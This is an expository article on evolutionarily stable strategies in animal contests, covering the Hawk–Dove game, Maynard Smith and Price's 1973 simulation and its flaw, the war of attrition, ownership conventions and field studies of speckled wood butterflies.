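# Evolutionarily stable strategies and the assumption that animals are short-sighted and genetically programmed

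## How game theory came to be applied to animals

Evolutionary game theory is a method for working out which traits natural selection will favour when a trait's success depends on what the rest of the population is doing. Its central concept is the evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS), which no rare mutant can invade by natural selection once nearly everyone in the population uses it. The British biologist John Maynard Smith and George Price, an American without formal training in biology, brought the concept into general use in a 1973 paper on why animals of the same species so often fight without hurting each other. Models in this tradition usually assume that an animal inherits its strategy from its parents and plays it without looking ahead. In a 2023 review of the field, *Game theory in biology*, Leimar and McNamara urged modellers to include realistic behavioural mechanisms in their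 games. How much difference that would make depends on what an animal inherits.

### The puzzle of restrained fighting

*The Logic of Animal Conflict* (Maynard Smith and Price, 1973) began with animals that have inefficient weapons or don't make full use of the weapons they have. In many snake species, males wrestle each other without using their fangs. Mule deer bucks crash antlers furiously but do not strike when an opponent turns away and exposes its flank. The Arabian oryx's horns are so long and point so far backwards that two males must kneel with their heads between their knees to fight. This is puzzling because the winner of a fight gains mates, rank or territory, and so passes on more of its genes than the loser. One would therefore expect selection to have produced efficient weapons and animals that use them.

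Konrad Lorenz, one of the founders of ethology (the biological study of behaviour), had collected cases of the same kind. Mark Ridley retells one in *Evolution and Theory of Games*, his London Review of Books review of Maynard Smith's later book. Two male cichlid fish display side-on, beat their tails, then grip and pull each other by the mouth. Sometimes one fish is ready for the mouth-pulling a few seconds early and lunges while its rival's flank is still exposed, but it stops before its teeth touch the skin.

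Lorenz saw no puzzle in animals' restraint when fighting, because he thought they behaved for the good of the species. The biologist Julian Huxley argued that dangerous fighting would reduce a species' chances of survival. In *The Fighting Behavior of Animals*, Eibl-Eibesfeldt (1961) also pointed to the serious disadvantages if losers regularly died, and held that animals' way of fighting is inborn rather than learned, like their horns or antlers. The idea that fighting animals follow an inborn programme therefore predates the use of game theory to explain their behaviour. Maynard Smith and Price largely kept that idea but replaced the explanation based on the good of the species.

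Maynard Smith and Price objected to explaining restraint by its benefit to the species. Suppose every snake in a species wrestles fairly, and a mutant appears that bites. It wins its fights, mates more often, and leaves offspring that also bite. The species may be worse off, but all the snakes share that harm, and only the biters gain. Selection between groups could hold biting back only if groups full of biters died out faster than biters spread inside the surviving groups. Maynard Smith and Price did not rule this out, but they thought the necessary conditions were unusual, whereas restrained fighting is common and animals have elaborate anatomy suited to it. So restraint had to benefit the individual that shows it, and they needed a way to calculate when it would.

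### The vocabulary of games

The simplest model of the problem is the Hawk–Dove game. The main model in the 1973 paper was a computer simulation of fights lasting many moves, and *The early rise and spread of evolutionary game theory* (Grodwohl and Parker, 2023) describes Hawk–Dove as a later simplification of it to a single move. Many accounts, including the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002), place Hawk–Dove in the 1973 paper, but Leimar and McNamara point out that this is not strictly correct.

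Two equally strong animals, the players, compete for a resource. A strategy specifies what an individual does in every situation in the game, and this game has two. A Hawk attacks and continues until it wins or is injured. A Dove only displays, and retreats if the other attacks. The payoff is the change in expected reproductive success, or fitness, from the encounter. In this example, winning adds 20 units of fitness and an injury subtracts 60. When two Hawks meet, each has an even chance of winning or being injured, so its expected payoff is ½ × 20 − ½ × 60 = −20. When two Doves meet, each wins half the time and neither is injured, so the expected payoff is 10. The table shows the payoff to the animal named on the left.

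| | against a Hawk | against a Dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | −20 | 20 |
| Dove | 0 | 10 |

Game theorists look first for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by changing alone. One Hawk facing one Dove is an equilibrium, because the Hawk would drop from 20 to 10 by turning Dove, and the Dove from 0 to −20 by turning Hawk. But this requires the two animals to play different strategies, and if nothing distinguishes them, they have no way to settle who plays which. In another equilibrium, both animals use the same mixed strategy, meaning that they choose among actions with set probabilities. If each plays Hawk with probability one third, Hawk and Dove both earn an average of 6⅔ against that strategy, so neither animal gains by changing.

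Biologists apply the game to a whole population rather than a single pair. The strategy that nearly everyone uses is called the resident, and a rare alternative is called a mutant. Where Doves are resident, almost every fight is against a Dove, so a mutant Hawk earns 20 while the residents earn 10, and Hawks spread. Where Hawks are resident, they earn −20 against each other, and a mutant Dove does better by running away and earning 0. Whether a Hawk does better than a Dove therefore depends on how common Hawks already are, which is called frequency dependence. If a fraction *p* of the population plays Hawk, a Hawk averages 20 − 40*p* and a Dove 10 − 10*p*, and the two are equal when *p* is one third. For any prize *V* smaller than the loss from injury *C*, they are equal when *p* is *V*/*C*.

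Game theory is needed only for traits whose value depends on what other animals do. The *Introduction* to Maynard Smith's *Evolution and the Theory of Games* (1982) illustrates this by contrasting a soaring bird's wings with its habit of dispersing. Understanding the wings requires knowledge of air, lift, drag and the limits of feathers, but not of other birds' wings. Whether a bird should leave home, however, depends on where the others have gone, since it must find mates and avoid competitors.

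The model produces restraint without assuming that animals act for the good of the species. Two thirds of the behaviour is Dove-like because, at that frequency, attacking more often would not raise an animal's payoff. This balance is not the best outcome for the species. Animals would average 10 in an all-Dove population, compared with 6⅔ at the balance, but Hawks can invade a population of Doves. The formal definition of an ESS builds on this kind of comparison and also has to deal with mutants that do exactly as well as the residents.

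In the model, restraint should fail when the prize is worth more than avoiding injury. Hawk then does better against either opponent, so the whole population should fight. Leimar and McNamara cite newly emerged honeybee queens, which fight to the death although they are likely to be relatives. At most one can inherit the colony, so a queen that withdrew would gain nothing by surviving. The 1973 paper put most weight on the risk that a victim will hit back. Leimar and McNamara conclude that this risk matters less than how much an animal can still expect to reproduce if it gives up, and the bees support their conclusion. Ridley suspected that Lorenz had exaggerated how common restrained fighting is, but the behavior needs explaining even if it is not universal.

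### Fitness in place of utility, selection in place of reasoning

The mathematics came from a theory about people, the theory of games that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944 as a contribution to economics. In its classical form, the theory is about what a reasonable player should do against a reasonable opponent. Maynard Smith, interviewed by Richard Dawkins in 1997 for Web of Stories' *Developing the Evolutionary Stable Strategy theory*, explained that with animals there is no need to assume a clever opponent, since the animal is "probably as thick as two planks".

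Selection over generations takes the place of cleverness. Animals with different strategies meet, and their payoffs affect how many offspring they leave. The offspring resemble their parents, so the more successful strategies become more common. This changes which opponents each strategy meets, and therefore the payoffs in the next generation. An ESS is a point at which this process can come to rest, without any animal having compared the payoffs. When biologists speak of an animal's "decision" in this context, they are describing what it does, without claiming that it consciously calculates.

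Game theory also requires a numerical value, or utility, for each outcome, and Maynard Smith thought these values were easier to assign for animals than for people. *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts* (Maynard Smith, 1974) observes that utilities for people depend on how much they want each outcome. People differ in what they want, and there is no obvious common measure for money, a broken leg and death. For animals shaped by selection, the common measure is fitness, the number of offspring an animal can expect to leave, which both food and injury affect. Maynard Smith called this equivalence of utility and fitness the main justification for applying game theory to animal contests.

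To show how gains and losses are counted, the paper takes the example of two birds that want the same territory. The winner gains the difference between the breeding success it can expect there and what it could expect in the second-best place, where the loser must go. A long dispute reduces breeding success by delaying the start of the season and using energy on display. Similarly, the value of winning a piece of food is the effort the loser must make to find another like it, not the energy in the food. Maynard Smith says this holds "at least in principle". Somebody still has to measure how many fewer chicks a bird raises after a week's delay, and an error in that measurement changes the prediction.

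In Web of Stories' *The point of evolutionary game theory*, another part of the 1997 interview, Maynard Smith said he had taken little more than the payoff matrix from the classical theory. He said his own version depended entirely on heredity, since success in the game determines how many children a player has, and the children are like the player. He therefore doubted that economists were entitled to borrow the theory back.

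Learning, like heredity, can stand in for reasoning. Sigmund (2005), in *John Maynard Smith and Evolutionary Game Theory*, quotes a part of John Nash's doctoral thesis that went unpublished at the time. In it, Nash imagined populations of players who need not understand the game or reason about it, but who learn from experience how the available choices turn out. He argued that their average behaviour would also form an equilibrium. Nash's account requires animals that learn during their lives, whereas in Maynard Smith's a population may reach the same equilibrium through births and deaths.

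### Earlier versions of the idea

The oldest successful argument of this type concerns the ratio of sons to daughters. Ronald Fisher, a founder of population genetics, gave an influential version in 1930 without mentioning games. Every offspring has one father and one mother, so if only a third of a population is male, the average male has twice as many offspring as the average female. Parents who tend to produce sons will then have more grandchildren than others. Sons become more common, and the advantage disappears as the ratio approaches one to one. The same happens in reverse if females are scarce. The ratio settles at one to one even in species where most males never mate and a breeder acting for the good of the herd would keep far fewer of them.

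Hamilton (1967), in *Extraordinary Sex Ratios*, treated the choice of a sex ratio as a game played by the individual against the population, and then changed Fisher's assumptions. In some small insects, several females lay their eggs on one host, and the young mate there before the daughters fly off. Brothers then compete for the same few mates, so extra sons are partly wasted. With *n* mothers to a host, Hamilton's approximate analysis gave (*n* − 1)/2*n* as the "unbeatable" proportion of sons. This is a quarter for two mothers and approaches Fisher's half as *n* grows. For a single mother it is zero, meaning only enough sons to fertilise her daughters. Hamilton also showed why a ratio set for the population's benefit would be fragile. A few wandering males that reach a group short of males will father a large share of the next generation and spread whatever genes led to their production.

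Fisher suggested in 1958 that relations between species resemble games of skill. Richard Lewontin applied game theory explicitly to evolution in 1961. In his version, a species played against nature and should choose the strategy that gave it the best chance of survival under the worst conditions. Maynard Smith objected that this tacitly assumed group selection, and that the cautious strategy it recommends is not in general an ESS. Sigmund remarks that Fisher and Lewontin both left out competition within a population, and therefore how a strategy's success depends on how common it is.

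The immediate stimulus was George Price's manuscript "Antlers, Intraspecific Combat, and Altruism", which was never published. Oren Harman, who rediscovered it and told its history in *Birth of the first ESS* (2011), found that Price had sent it to *Nature* in August 1968. Price knew the Cold War literature on deterrence well, and Leimar and McNamara think it likely that this literature gave him his central idea, that an animal holds back from dangerous attack because its opponent might retaliate. Maynard Smith, the referee, recalled in Web of Stories' *My first encounters with game theory, courtesy of George Price* that the paper ran to fifty pages and made its case in words, without formal proof. He liked it but told *Nature* that it was too long, and suggested publishing an abstract there and the full text elsewhere.

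Price put the manuscript aside. Maynard Smith spent part of 1970 in Chicago working out the idea mathematically. When he wanted to cite Price, he found that Price had not published the work, and he eventually tracked him down in London. He wrote in the acknowledgements of a book that came out before their joint paper that "Dr Price is better at having ideas than at publishing them". Maynard Smith credited Price with the argument from retaliation, and himself with the use of game theory and the definition of an ESS.

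### What an animal might inherit

Maynard Smith and Price wrote that it is probably "easier for genetics to program a snake" never to bite in certain situations than to bite only up to a certain strength. They were discussing how simple a rule has to be before it can evolve, and did not specify what kind of thing the genes supply. There are at least four possibilities, which the example of a bird disputing a territory can illustrate.

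A bird might inherit an action, such as always attacking or always giving way. It might inherit a response rule, which sets its next action from the other bird's last one, such as displaying until the other bird attacks and then attacking in return. It might inherit a learning rule, which changes its behaviour according to the rewards it has received, so that it becomes quicker to leave after losing several fights. Or it might inherit preferences, such as how strongly it is drawn to the territory and how averse it is to injury, and work out what to do in each case.

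The 1973 paper already went beyond the first of these. Its strategies were rules that depended on what had happened so far in the current fight, and the one it favoured, a retaliator, is a response rule. But the rules took no account of earlier fights, so they left out learning. Maynard Smith (1982), in *The basic model*, defined a strategy as a behavioural phenotype, a complete account of how an individual would act in any circumstances it might meet. All four candidates can be made to fit that definition, but selection acts on them differently. A mutation in an action changes one piece of behaviour, whereas a mutation in a learning rule or a preference may change behaviour in every contest the bird enters, and its opponents may adjust to it within their own lifetimes, long before selection has acted on them.

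In the same chapter Maynard Smith admitted that in 1973 he had been unaware of many of the assumptions he was making. Two words now commonly used for these assumptions, "programmed" and "short-sighted", are ambiguous. Calling a bird programmed can mean that its genes fix what it does, or only that they fix how it comes to do it, which is true even of a bird that learns. "Short-sighted" can describe natural selection, which takes no account of later consequences, or the bird, which may ignore its rival's next move, its next meeting with the same rival, or the rest of its own life.

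## What makes a strategy evolutionarily stable

One can define an ESS without settling whether animals inherit actions, rules or preferences. The definition needs only a list of possible strategies and the average payoff that each earns against each. Write *E*(*I*, *J*) for the expected payoff to an animal that plays *I* when its opponent plays *J*. Maynard Smith and Price called *I* an ESS if, for every alternative strategy *J*, either

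*E*(*I*, *I*) > *E*(*J*, *I*)

or

*E*(*I*, *I*) = *E*(*J*, *I*) and *E*(*I*, *J*) > *E*(*J*, *J*).

To be evolutionarily stable, a resident strategy must do at least as well against itself as any mutant strategy does against it. If a mutant does equally well, the resident must do better against the mutant than the mutant does against itself. This tie-break matters in more cases than one might expect.

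### Where the tie-break comes from

Maynard Smith derived the tie-break in 1974 from the payoffs in a population that contains both strategies. Suppose that a share *q* of the animals play *J*, that the rest play *I*, and that they meet at random. Their average payoffs are

*W*(*I*) = (1 − *q*) *E*(*I*, *I*) + *q* *E*(*I*, *J*)

*W*(*J*) = (1 − *q*) *E*(*J*, *I*) + *q* *E*(*J*, *J*)

and the resident's advantage is the difference between them:

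*W*(*I*) − *W*(*J*) = (1 − *q*) [*E*(*I*, *I*) − *E*(*J*, *I*)] + *q* [*E*(*I*, *J*) − *E*(*J*, *J*)].

While the mutant is rare, *q* is close to zero and the first bracket gets nearly all the weight. If that bracket is positive, a rare mutant dies out however well mutants do against each other. If it is zero, the sign of the difference depends on the few contests in which the opponent is a mutant. Maynard Smith and Price argued that these contests matter because a mutant that ties with the resident can become more common by genetic drift, the chance variation in how many offspring animals leave, and mutants will then meet each other often.

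Every ESS is a Nash equilibrium, because both versions of the definition require *E*(*I*, *I*) to be at least as large as *E*(*J*, *I*). If both players use *I*, neither gains by switching alone. But not every Nash equilibrium is an ESS, because a Nash equilibrium allows *J* to do as well against *I* as *I* does, and sets no further condition when they tie. For example, if strategy *A* earns 1 against any opponent, and strategy *B* earns 1 against *A* and 2 against another *B*, then two players who both use *A* are in equilibrium, since neither gains by switching to *B*. But a population of *A* is not stable, because a few *B* mutants would do as well as everyone else against *A* and better when they meet each other.

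Maynard Smith and Parker also pointed out, in *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests* (1976), that a strategy can be shown to be an ESS only against a specified set of alternatives, so it may no longer qualify when somebody thinks of a new mutant. Some games have no ESS. John Haigh, a mathematician who wrote the appendix to Maynard Smith's 1974 paper, proved that a game with two pure strategies (strategies that always take the same action) has an ESS, apart from trivial cases in which the choice makes no difference. He then constructed a game with three pure strategies and no ESS, in which the second strategy can invade the first, the third can invade the second, and the first can invade the third. All three earn the same against one particular mixture, but this mixture fails the tie-break. Maynard Smith reported that a simulated population playing a game of this kind cycled and never settled,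 though the games he had considered as models of real biology all had at least one ESS.

### The Hawk–Dove game in full

The Hawk–Dove game illustrates the tie-break. This time, the prize adds *V* = 4 and an injury subtracts *C* = 10, which gives the following payoffs.

| | against a Hawk | against a Dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | −3 | 4 |
| Dove | 0 | 2 |

As with the earlier payoffs, Hawks and Doves can each invade a population of the other, so neither pure strategy is an ESS. Against an opponent that plays Hawk with probability *p*, Hawk earns 4 − 7*p* and Dove earns 2 − 2*p*. These payoffs are equal when *p* = *V*/*C*, which is 0.4 here.

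Against an opponent that plays Hawk with probability 0.4, everything ties. Hawk earns 1.2, Dove earns 1.2, and so does any mixture of them. Maynard Smith and Parker noted that this is true of mixed strategies in general, since a component that earned more than the others would increase in frequency. Stability therefore rests wholly on the tie-break. Suppose a mutant plays Hawk with some other probability *y*. Against this mutant, the resident earns more than the mutant itself does by

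(0.4 − *y*)(2 − 5*y*) = 5(0.4 − *y*)²,

which is positive for every *y* except 0.4. If the mutant always plays Hawk, for instance, the resident averages −1.2 against it while the mutant averages −3 against its own kind. Playing Hawk with probability 0.4 is therefore an ESS, and it is the only one in this game.

The average payoff in a population that plays Hawk with probability *p* is 2 − 5*p*², so selection lowers the average in a population that starts as all Doves from 2 to 1.2.

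### The simulation of 1973

Maynard Smith and Price simulated longer fights, in which two animals took turns to make a conventional move (such as wrestling), make a dangerous one (such as biting) or retreat, which ended the contest. They compared five strategies. Mouse never makes a dangerous move and retreats as soon as it receives one. Hawk makes only dangerous moves until it wins or is seriously injured. Bully makes dangerous moves against an opponent that fights conventionally, switches to conventional moves if the opponent responds with a dangerous one, and retreats if the opponent does so again. Retaliator fights conventionally but answers a dangerous move with another. Prober-Retaliator does much the same, but one time in twenty it makes a dangerous move unprovoked, and it continues making them if the opponent doesn't retaliate.

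The computer simulated 2,000 contests for each of the fifteen possible pairings of the five strategies. A dangerous move had a one in ten chance of causing serious injury. An animal received 60 for winning, −100 for being seriously injured, and −2 for each scratch, the paper's term for an opponent's dangerous move that did no serious harm. Animals that escaped serious injury also received up to 20 for the time and energy saved by a short contest. The table gives the average payoff to the strategy on the left.

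| | Retaliator | Mouse | Prober-Retaliator | Hawk | Bully |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retaliator | 29.0 | 29.0 | 23.1 | −22.3 | 57.1 |
| Mouse | 29.0 | 29.0 | 17.2 | 19.5 | 19.5 |
| Prober-Retaliator | 26.9 | 56.7 | 21.9 | −20.1 | 59.4 |
| Hawk | −18.1 | 80.0 | −18.9 | −19.5 | 74.6 |
| Bully | 11.9 | 80.0 | 11.2 | 4.9 | 41.5 |

A strategy fails the test for stability if any other strategy in its column earns more than it earns against itself. Hawk fails because it earns −19.5 against itself, and both Mouse and Bully do better against it. Mouse and Bully also fail, and Prober-Retaliator fails narrowly, since it earns 21.9 against itself and Retaliator earns 23.1 against it. Nothing in the Retaliator column exceeds the 29.0 that Retaliator earns against itself. Maynard Smith and Price concluded that Retaliator is an ESS, "though Mouse does equally well".

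That concession means Retaliator is not evolutionarily stable by their own definition, which appears later in the same paper. Mouse earns 29.0 against Retaliator, exactly what Retaliator earns against itself, so the tie-break applies. Retaliator would then have to earn more against Mouse than Mouse earns against itself, but both figures are again 29.0. Neither strategy ever makes the first dangerous move, so when the two meet there is nothing to retaliate against and they behave identically. Selection therefore favors neither over the other, and Mice can accumulate by drift.

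Prober-Retaliator earns 56.7 from a Mouse and 26.9 from a Retaliator, while Retaliator earns 29.0 from either, so Prober-Retaliator does better once Mice make up more than about 7 per cent of the population. Maynard Smith and Price gave this figure, and they remarked that young, old, sick or injured animals would behave like Mice for non-genetic reasons, so a share of 7 per cent is not unlikely. Occasional mutants of other kinds could break the tie between Retaliator and Mouse either way. A few Bullies would favour Retaliator, which earns 57.1 from them while Mouse earns only 19.5. A few Hawks would favour Mouse, because a Mouse runs from a Hawk and a Retaliator stays and gets hurt.

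J. S. Gale and L. J. Eaves soon published a correction in *Nature* in 1975. As Maynard Smith and Parker summarised it, the same five strategies allow another ESS, a mixture of Hawks and Bullies. The payoffs in the table confirm this. With about 58 per cent Hawks and 42 per cent Bullies, both earn roughly 20.4, while Mouse, the best of the other three, earns 19.5. The margin is small, but nearly every fight in such a population starts with a dangerous attack. Maynard Smith and Parker accepted the correction and thought it unsurprising. Which outcome a species reaches would depend on how its ancestors behaved, just as ostriches, antelopes and kangaroos evolved different ways of moving fast over open plains. However, they continued to call retaliation an ESS, even though its tie with Mouse rules that out.

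Maynard Smith and Price used simulation mainly to find out whether selection on individuals could account for limited fighting even in theory. Despite the error, their table is enough to show that it could, because a Hawk among Retaliators earns −18.1 while the Retaliators earn 29.0. But the table cannot support the stronger claim that evolution must lead to restraint backed by retaliation.

### Contests of endurance

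When two Retaliators meet, neither hurts the other, and the simulation stopped such contests after a set number of moves. Real animals have to end them somehow. If neither can injure the other, the one prepared to go on longer wins, and biologists call this game the war of attrition. Let the prize be worth *V*, and measure the length of a contest by the fitness each animal loses. If one animal is prepared to lose *m*₁ and the other a smaller amount *m*₂, the contest ends when the second gives up. Both have then lost *m*₂, so the winner nets *V* − *m*₂ and the loser −*m*₂.

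No fixed limit is an ESS. If everyone stops at *m*, each wins half its contests and averages *V*/2 − *m*, so a mutant that holds out slightly longer wins every time and gets *V* − *m*. Limits don't keep rising for ever, because once *m* exceeds *V*/2 the residents' average payoff is negative, and a mutant that gives up immediately does better by getting zero.

Maynard Smith therefore looked for a mixed strategy that chooses its limit at random, with a probability density *p*(*x*) such that every fixed limit *m* earns the same against it. The expected payoff to a fixed limit *m* is

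*E*(*m*) = ∫₀^*m* (*V* − *x*) *p*(*x*) d*x* − *m* ∫_*m*^∞ *p*(*x*) d*x*.

The first term covers opponents that give up before *m*, and the second covers opponents that last longer. For this to stay the same whatever *m* is, its derivative must be zero, which gives

*V p*(*m*) = ∫_*m*^∞ *p*(*x*) d*x*.

One can read this as a balance at each instant. Among opponents that have lasted until *m*, a fraction 1/*V* will give up during the next unit of cost. Staying on for that unit costs 1 and brings a 1/*V* chance of a prize worth *V*, so on average the animal neither gains nor loses by staying. The density with this property is the negative exponential,

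*p*(*x*) = (1/*V*) e^(−*x*/*V*).

Most animals that follow this strategy give up early, and a few go on for a very long time. About 37 per cent of the time, an animal is prepared to lose more than the prize is worth. This is not necessarily foolish, because giving up would not recover what the animal has already lost. Maynard Smith and Parker noted that an animal could carry out the strategy by having a constant chance of giving up per unit of time, with selection adjusting the rate to 1/*V*. The animal would only need to inherit this rate, and would not have to plan when to stop, remember how long it has waited or anticipate its rival.

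Every limit earns the same expected payoff against the equilibrium strategy, and a limit of zero earns nothing, so the expected payoff at equilibrium is zero. Each contestant expects to win *V*/2 and to lose the same amount by competing. Because the payoffs against the resident are tied, stability again depends on how each strategy does against the mutant. Against a mutant with a fixed limit *m*, the resident's payoff exceeds the mutant's payoff against itself by 2*V*e^(−*m*/*V*) − 3*V*/2 + *m*. This difference is always positive, with a minimum of about 0.19*V* when *m* is about 0.69*V*, so the mixed strategy is an ESS.

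The model predicts that contests will vary greatly in length and that an animal will display at constant intensity until it leaves. If its display revealed that it was about to leave, its rival would outlast it. Maynard Smith found rather good agreement with both predictions in M. J. A. Simpson's 1968 study of Siamese fighting fish, in which eventual winners and losers behaved alike until near the end. He admitted that the model did not explain the variety of displays the fish used. In *Do Animals Respect Ownership?*, Maynard Smith (1989) recalled learning after the 1973 paper appeared that Geoff Parker's dung flies were already known to behave as the theory predicted. Threat displays in birds fit the model less well. Leimar and McNamara report that more motivated birds tend to use stronger threats, which reveal something about how far they will go.

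### Ownership as a convention

Two rational players who expected to gain nothing from a war of attrition would toss a coin for the prize instead. In 1974 Maynard Smith argued that animals could evolve something equivalent if each contest had some asymmetry that both animals recognised, such as which of them had arrived first. The asymmetry only has to give the two animals different roles. It need not make either animal stronger or the prize more valuable to it.

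Suppose again that *V* = 4 and *C* = 10 in Hawk–Dove, but now every animal is the owner in half its contests and the intruder in the other half. The strategy "play Hawk if owner, Dove if intruder" is called Bourgeois. When two Bourgeois animals meet, the owner keeps the prize without a fight, so each animal averages 2, the same as in a population of Doves. A mutant that always plays Hawk averages only 0.5, because half the time it meets an owner that also plays Hawk. A Dove averages 1, and a mutant playing the old mixed strategy averages 0.8. All three do worse than Bourgeois, so the tie-break isn't needed. Playing Hawk with probability 0.4 is no longer an ESS once animals can tell owner from intruder.

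The strategy requires a conditional rule, since the same animal must be aggressive in one role and submissive in the other. Maynard Smith found an example in Hans Kummer's experiments on hamadryas baboons. Kummer put a male and an unfamiliar female together for fifteen minutes while a second male watched, and then let the second male in. The newcomer avoided conflict. When Kummer repeated the test with another female and swapped the males' roles, the male that had taken possession in the first test held back. A difference in strength cannot explain both results.

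However, the mathematics does not favour owners. "Play Dove if owner, Hawk if intruder" is an ESS under exactly the same conditions, because owner and intruder are only labels. Maynard Smith and Parker called such solutions paradoxical when the animal with less to gain or less strength wins. They conceded that they could not name a purely arbitrary asymmetry in nature, since any real difference probably has some effect on strength or on the value of winning. But they claimed that convention can settle a contest even without such effects.

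If intruders always won, animals would spend their lives displacing one another and few would have time to breed. In *From Hawks and Doves to Self-Consistent Games of Territorial Behavior*, Kokko, López-Sepulcre and Morrell (2006) examined whether this problem rules out the paradoxical solution, in which intruders always win. In their model, the value of a territory and the supply of vacancies depend on how often the animals fight, since deadly fights reduce competition and make waiting more attractive. The paradoxical solution remained stable wherever full respect for owners was stable. But when the model started with equally strong animals that fought over every territory, the population either stayed that way or evolved towards respect for owners, often only partial. A convention could therefore explain why owners win, provided we also know how the population started.

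### The speckled wood butterfly

The best-known test of the ownership convention began in the summer of 1976, when Nick Davies started watching speckled wood butterflies in Wytham Woods near Oxford. He told Sridhar (2018), in *Revisiting Davies 1978*, that he did not know Maynard Smith and Parker's paper at the time. Male speckled woods perch in patches of sunlight on the forest floor and wait for females. When another male arrives, the two spiral upwards together for a few seconds, and in Davies's observations the owner always returned to the patch.

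Davies netted an owner, waited for another male to settle in the sunspot, and then released the first. The newcomer won every time, even when it had been there for only a few minutes and its rival had held the spot for hours. Davies had expected the original owner to drive it out, based on his work with wagtails. In about five cases, he also managed to slip a second male onto an occupied sunspot without the first one noticing. When these males met, each apparently in the role of owner, they fought far longer than usual. Longer fights are expected under a convention, because it cannot settle a contest between two animals in the same role. To check whether time in the net had weakened the displaced males, Davies released some onto empty sunspots, and they quickly took possession. This shows that they could still hold a territory, but it didn't test their ability to fight for one.

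Later work on the same species contradicted him. In *Territorial defence and its seasonal decline in the speckled wood butterfly*, Wickman and Wiklund (1983) reported 17 cases in which an owner left for a few minutes, a newcomer landed, and the original owner took the sunspot back. The encounters they filmed lasted an average of 50 and 85 seconds on the first two days of the study but only 10 seconds after a week. If the butterflies simply deferred to the occupant, they would not have such long fights.

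One proposed explanation for why owners win was body heat. A male warms up in the sun, and the males Davies netted might have cooled. Kemp and Wiklund (2004), in *Residency effects in animal contests*, ruled this out with experiments on two populations, and also rejected the arbitrary convention as an explanation. They suggested that owners win because more aggressive males accumulate as residents of sunspots, and because winning makes these males more likely to win again.

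Recent experience also matters. In 2010, Bergman, Olofsson and Wiklund ran an experiment that separated its effect from that of any lasting difference between males. According to abugblog's *Knowledge is power for the sun spot owners* (2011), they put pairs of males in large outdoor cages with one prime sunspot and waited until one male dominated. They then removed the winner and left the loser in possession of the sunspot for half an hour, during which thirty of the losers repeatedly met a female and thirty were alone. When the original winner returned, half of the males that had met a female beat it, whereas most of those left alone lost again. Leimar and McNamara attribute the effect to persistence, since a male that has met females near a territory stays in the contest longer. They consider this broadly in line with a version of the war of attrition in which the reward varies from one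 contest to another.

Great tits give a similar result over longer periods. Krebs, in *Territorial defence in the great tit (Parus major)*, removed resident pairs, let replacements move in, and then released the original pairs. The longer the replacements had been there, the more likely they were to defeat the former residents. We would expect this if owners valued a place more as they learned about it, but not if they simply followed a rule of first come, first served.

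Davies now thinks he adopted the arbitrary-convention reading too quickly. In his view, sunspots fell vacant so often that most males got one eventually, "almost like seats on a bus", so a serious fight was not worth the trouble. Still, a sunspot has value. Bergman, Gotthard and colleagues (2007), in *Mating success of resident versus non-resident males in a territorial butterfly*, found that resident males in an enclosure with a single sunspot obtained about twice as many matings as non-residents. Both can be true if winning a sunspot today adds little to a male's chance of having one tomorrow.

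More radically, the males may not be contesting anything. *Uncertainty about flying conspecifics causes territorial contests of the Old World swallowtail* (2019) supports the view that male butterflies circle each other because they cannot tell what the other insect is, and so court or chase it by mistake. *Reexamining Sexual and Species Recognition in Butterflies* (2026) applies a related idea to an odd result in the speckled wood. Males that experimenters marked with a red dot won more often than males with a green one, perhaps because rivals found them less attractive and gave up the chase sooner. Davies had marked his butterflies in several colours without checking whether the colour made a difference, which he told Sridhar he should have done. If this view is right, the payoffs in a contest model do not explain why the two males keep flying around each other, although one still ends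 up with the sunspot.

Maynard Smith defended the convention in 1989 by arguing that any differences in value are usually irrelevant, because ownership would settle the contest without them. The argument is logically correct, but it shows only that this could happen, and the animal that seemed to be an example turned out to behave differently. Leimar and McNamara conclude that owners usually win because they are better fighters or because they estimate a higher value of winning. An estimate can change with experience, so a male may inherit a way of adjusting its persistence rather than the fixed response to ownership that the early models assumed.

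### When fighting becomes dangerous

Ownership affects who wins a fight, but how dangerous the fight becomes depends on how much harm an injury would do. In the Hawk–Dove model, that harm alone produces restraint, without any retaliators. In a model that counts offspring, the harm is the future reproduction an injured animal loses, so it is large for an animal with a long breeding life ahead.

The 1973 paper already contained this argument. Maynard Smith and Price observed that Hawk would become the best strategy in their simulation if retreating unhurt carried the same penalty as a serious injury. They had in mind a species in which each animal's reproduction depends entirely on a single fight. Raising the penalty for injury from 100 to 500, as for a long-lived animal with many chances to mate, would favour caution even more strongly. They treated these as parameter changes in a model about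 retaliation, whereas Leimar and McNamara make life history the main explanation.

Besides the duelling honeybee queens, their evidence includes some fig wasps, in which males that emerge in the same fig fight with their mandibles and seriously injure each other. A comparison across species found that injuries were more severe where fewer females emerge in a fig, and so where a male that withdraws has fewer chances to mate later. Male bowl and doily spiders fight over webs that contain females, which are hard to find. A model of these fights that included the risk of death correctly predicted whether a contest would end in a fatal injury or in one male giving up.

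The evolution of weapons supports the same conclusion. In many groups of animals, horns and tusks were at first short, sharp and dangerous, and later became larger, more elaborate and better suited to display and trials of strength. Geoff Parker argued in 1974 that the harmless part of a fight lets each animal judge which would win a dangerous one, so that the weaker can leave in time. Leaving benefits an animal only if it will have another chance. The stings of honeybee queens and the mandibles of fighting fig wasps have not evolved for display, and are still efficient at maiming and killing.

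## What it means to assume that strategies are inherited

A butterfly that inherits a way of adjusting its persistence still inherits a strategy. Yet biologists often describe the behaviour in ESS models as genetically programmed or determined. For example, Hofbauer (1979) wrote in *A Note on Evolutionary Stable Strategies and Game Dynamics* that Maynard Smith had introduced the ESS to explain the evolution of "genetically determined social behaviour". Such phrases can mean that offspring behave like their parents, that genes do not restrict which strategies can evolve, or that an animal's behaviour is rigid. The ESS method needs some form of the first two assumptions, but it does not require behaviour to be rigid.

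### Inherited rules and flexible behaviour

Hammerstein (2006) describes a strategy as a map from what a player knows to what it does, and therefore considers the term "conditional strategy" redundant. If an animal has memory, what it knows can include what has happened so far in the contest. The map can also give probabilities instead of a single action. Bourgeois is a simpler map, a single inherited rule for both owning and intruding.

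Maynard Smith combined a fixed trait with a flexible one in his 1974 paper on contests of endurance. In his example, some animals reveal in advance how long they will display. Each of their rivals inherits a fixed limit, and these limits are exponentially distributed across the population. But if an opponent shows that it will leave soon, the rival ignores its limit and stays until the opponent has gone, so it can win a contest that lasts longer than its inherited limit. Maynard Smith offered this example in case readers thought a strategy that uses information would be too complex to evolve.

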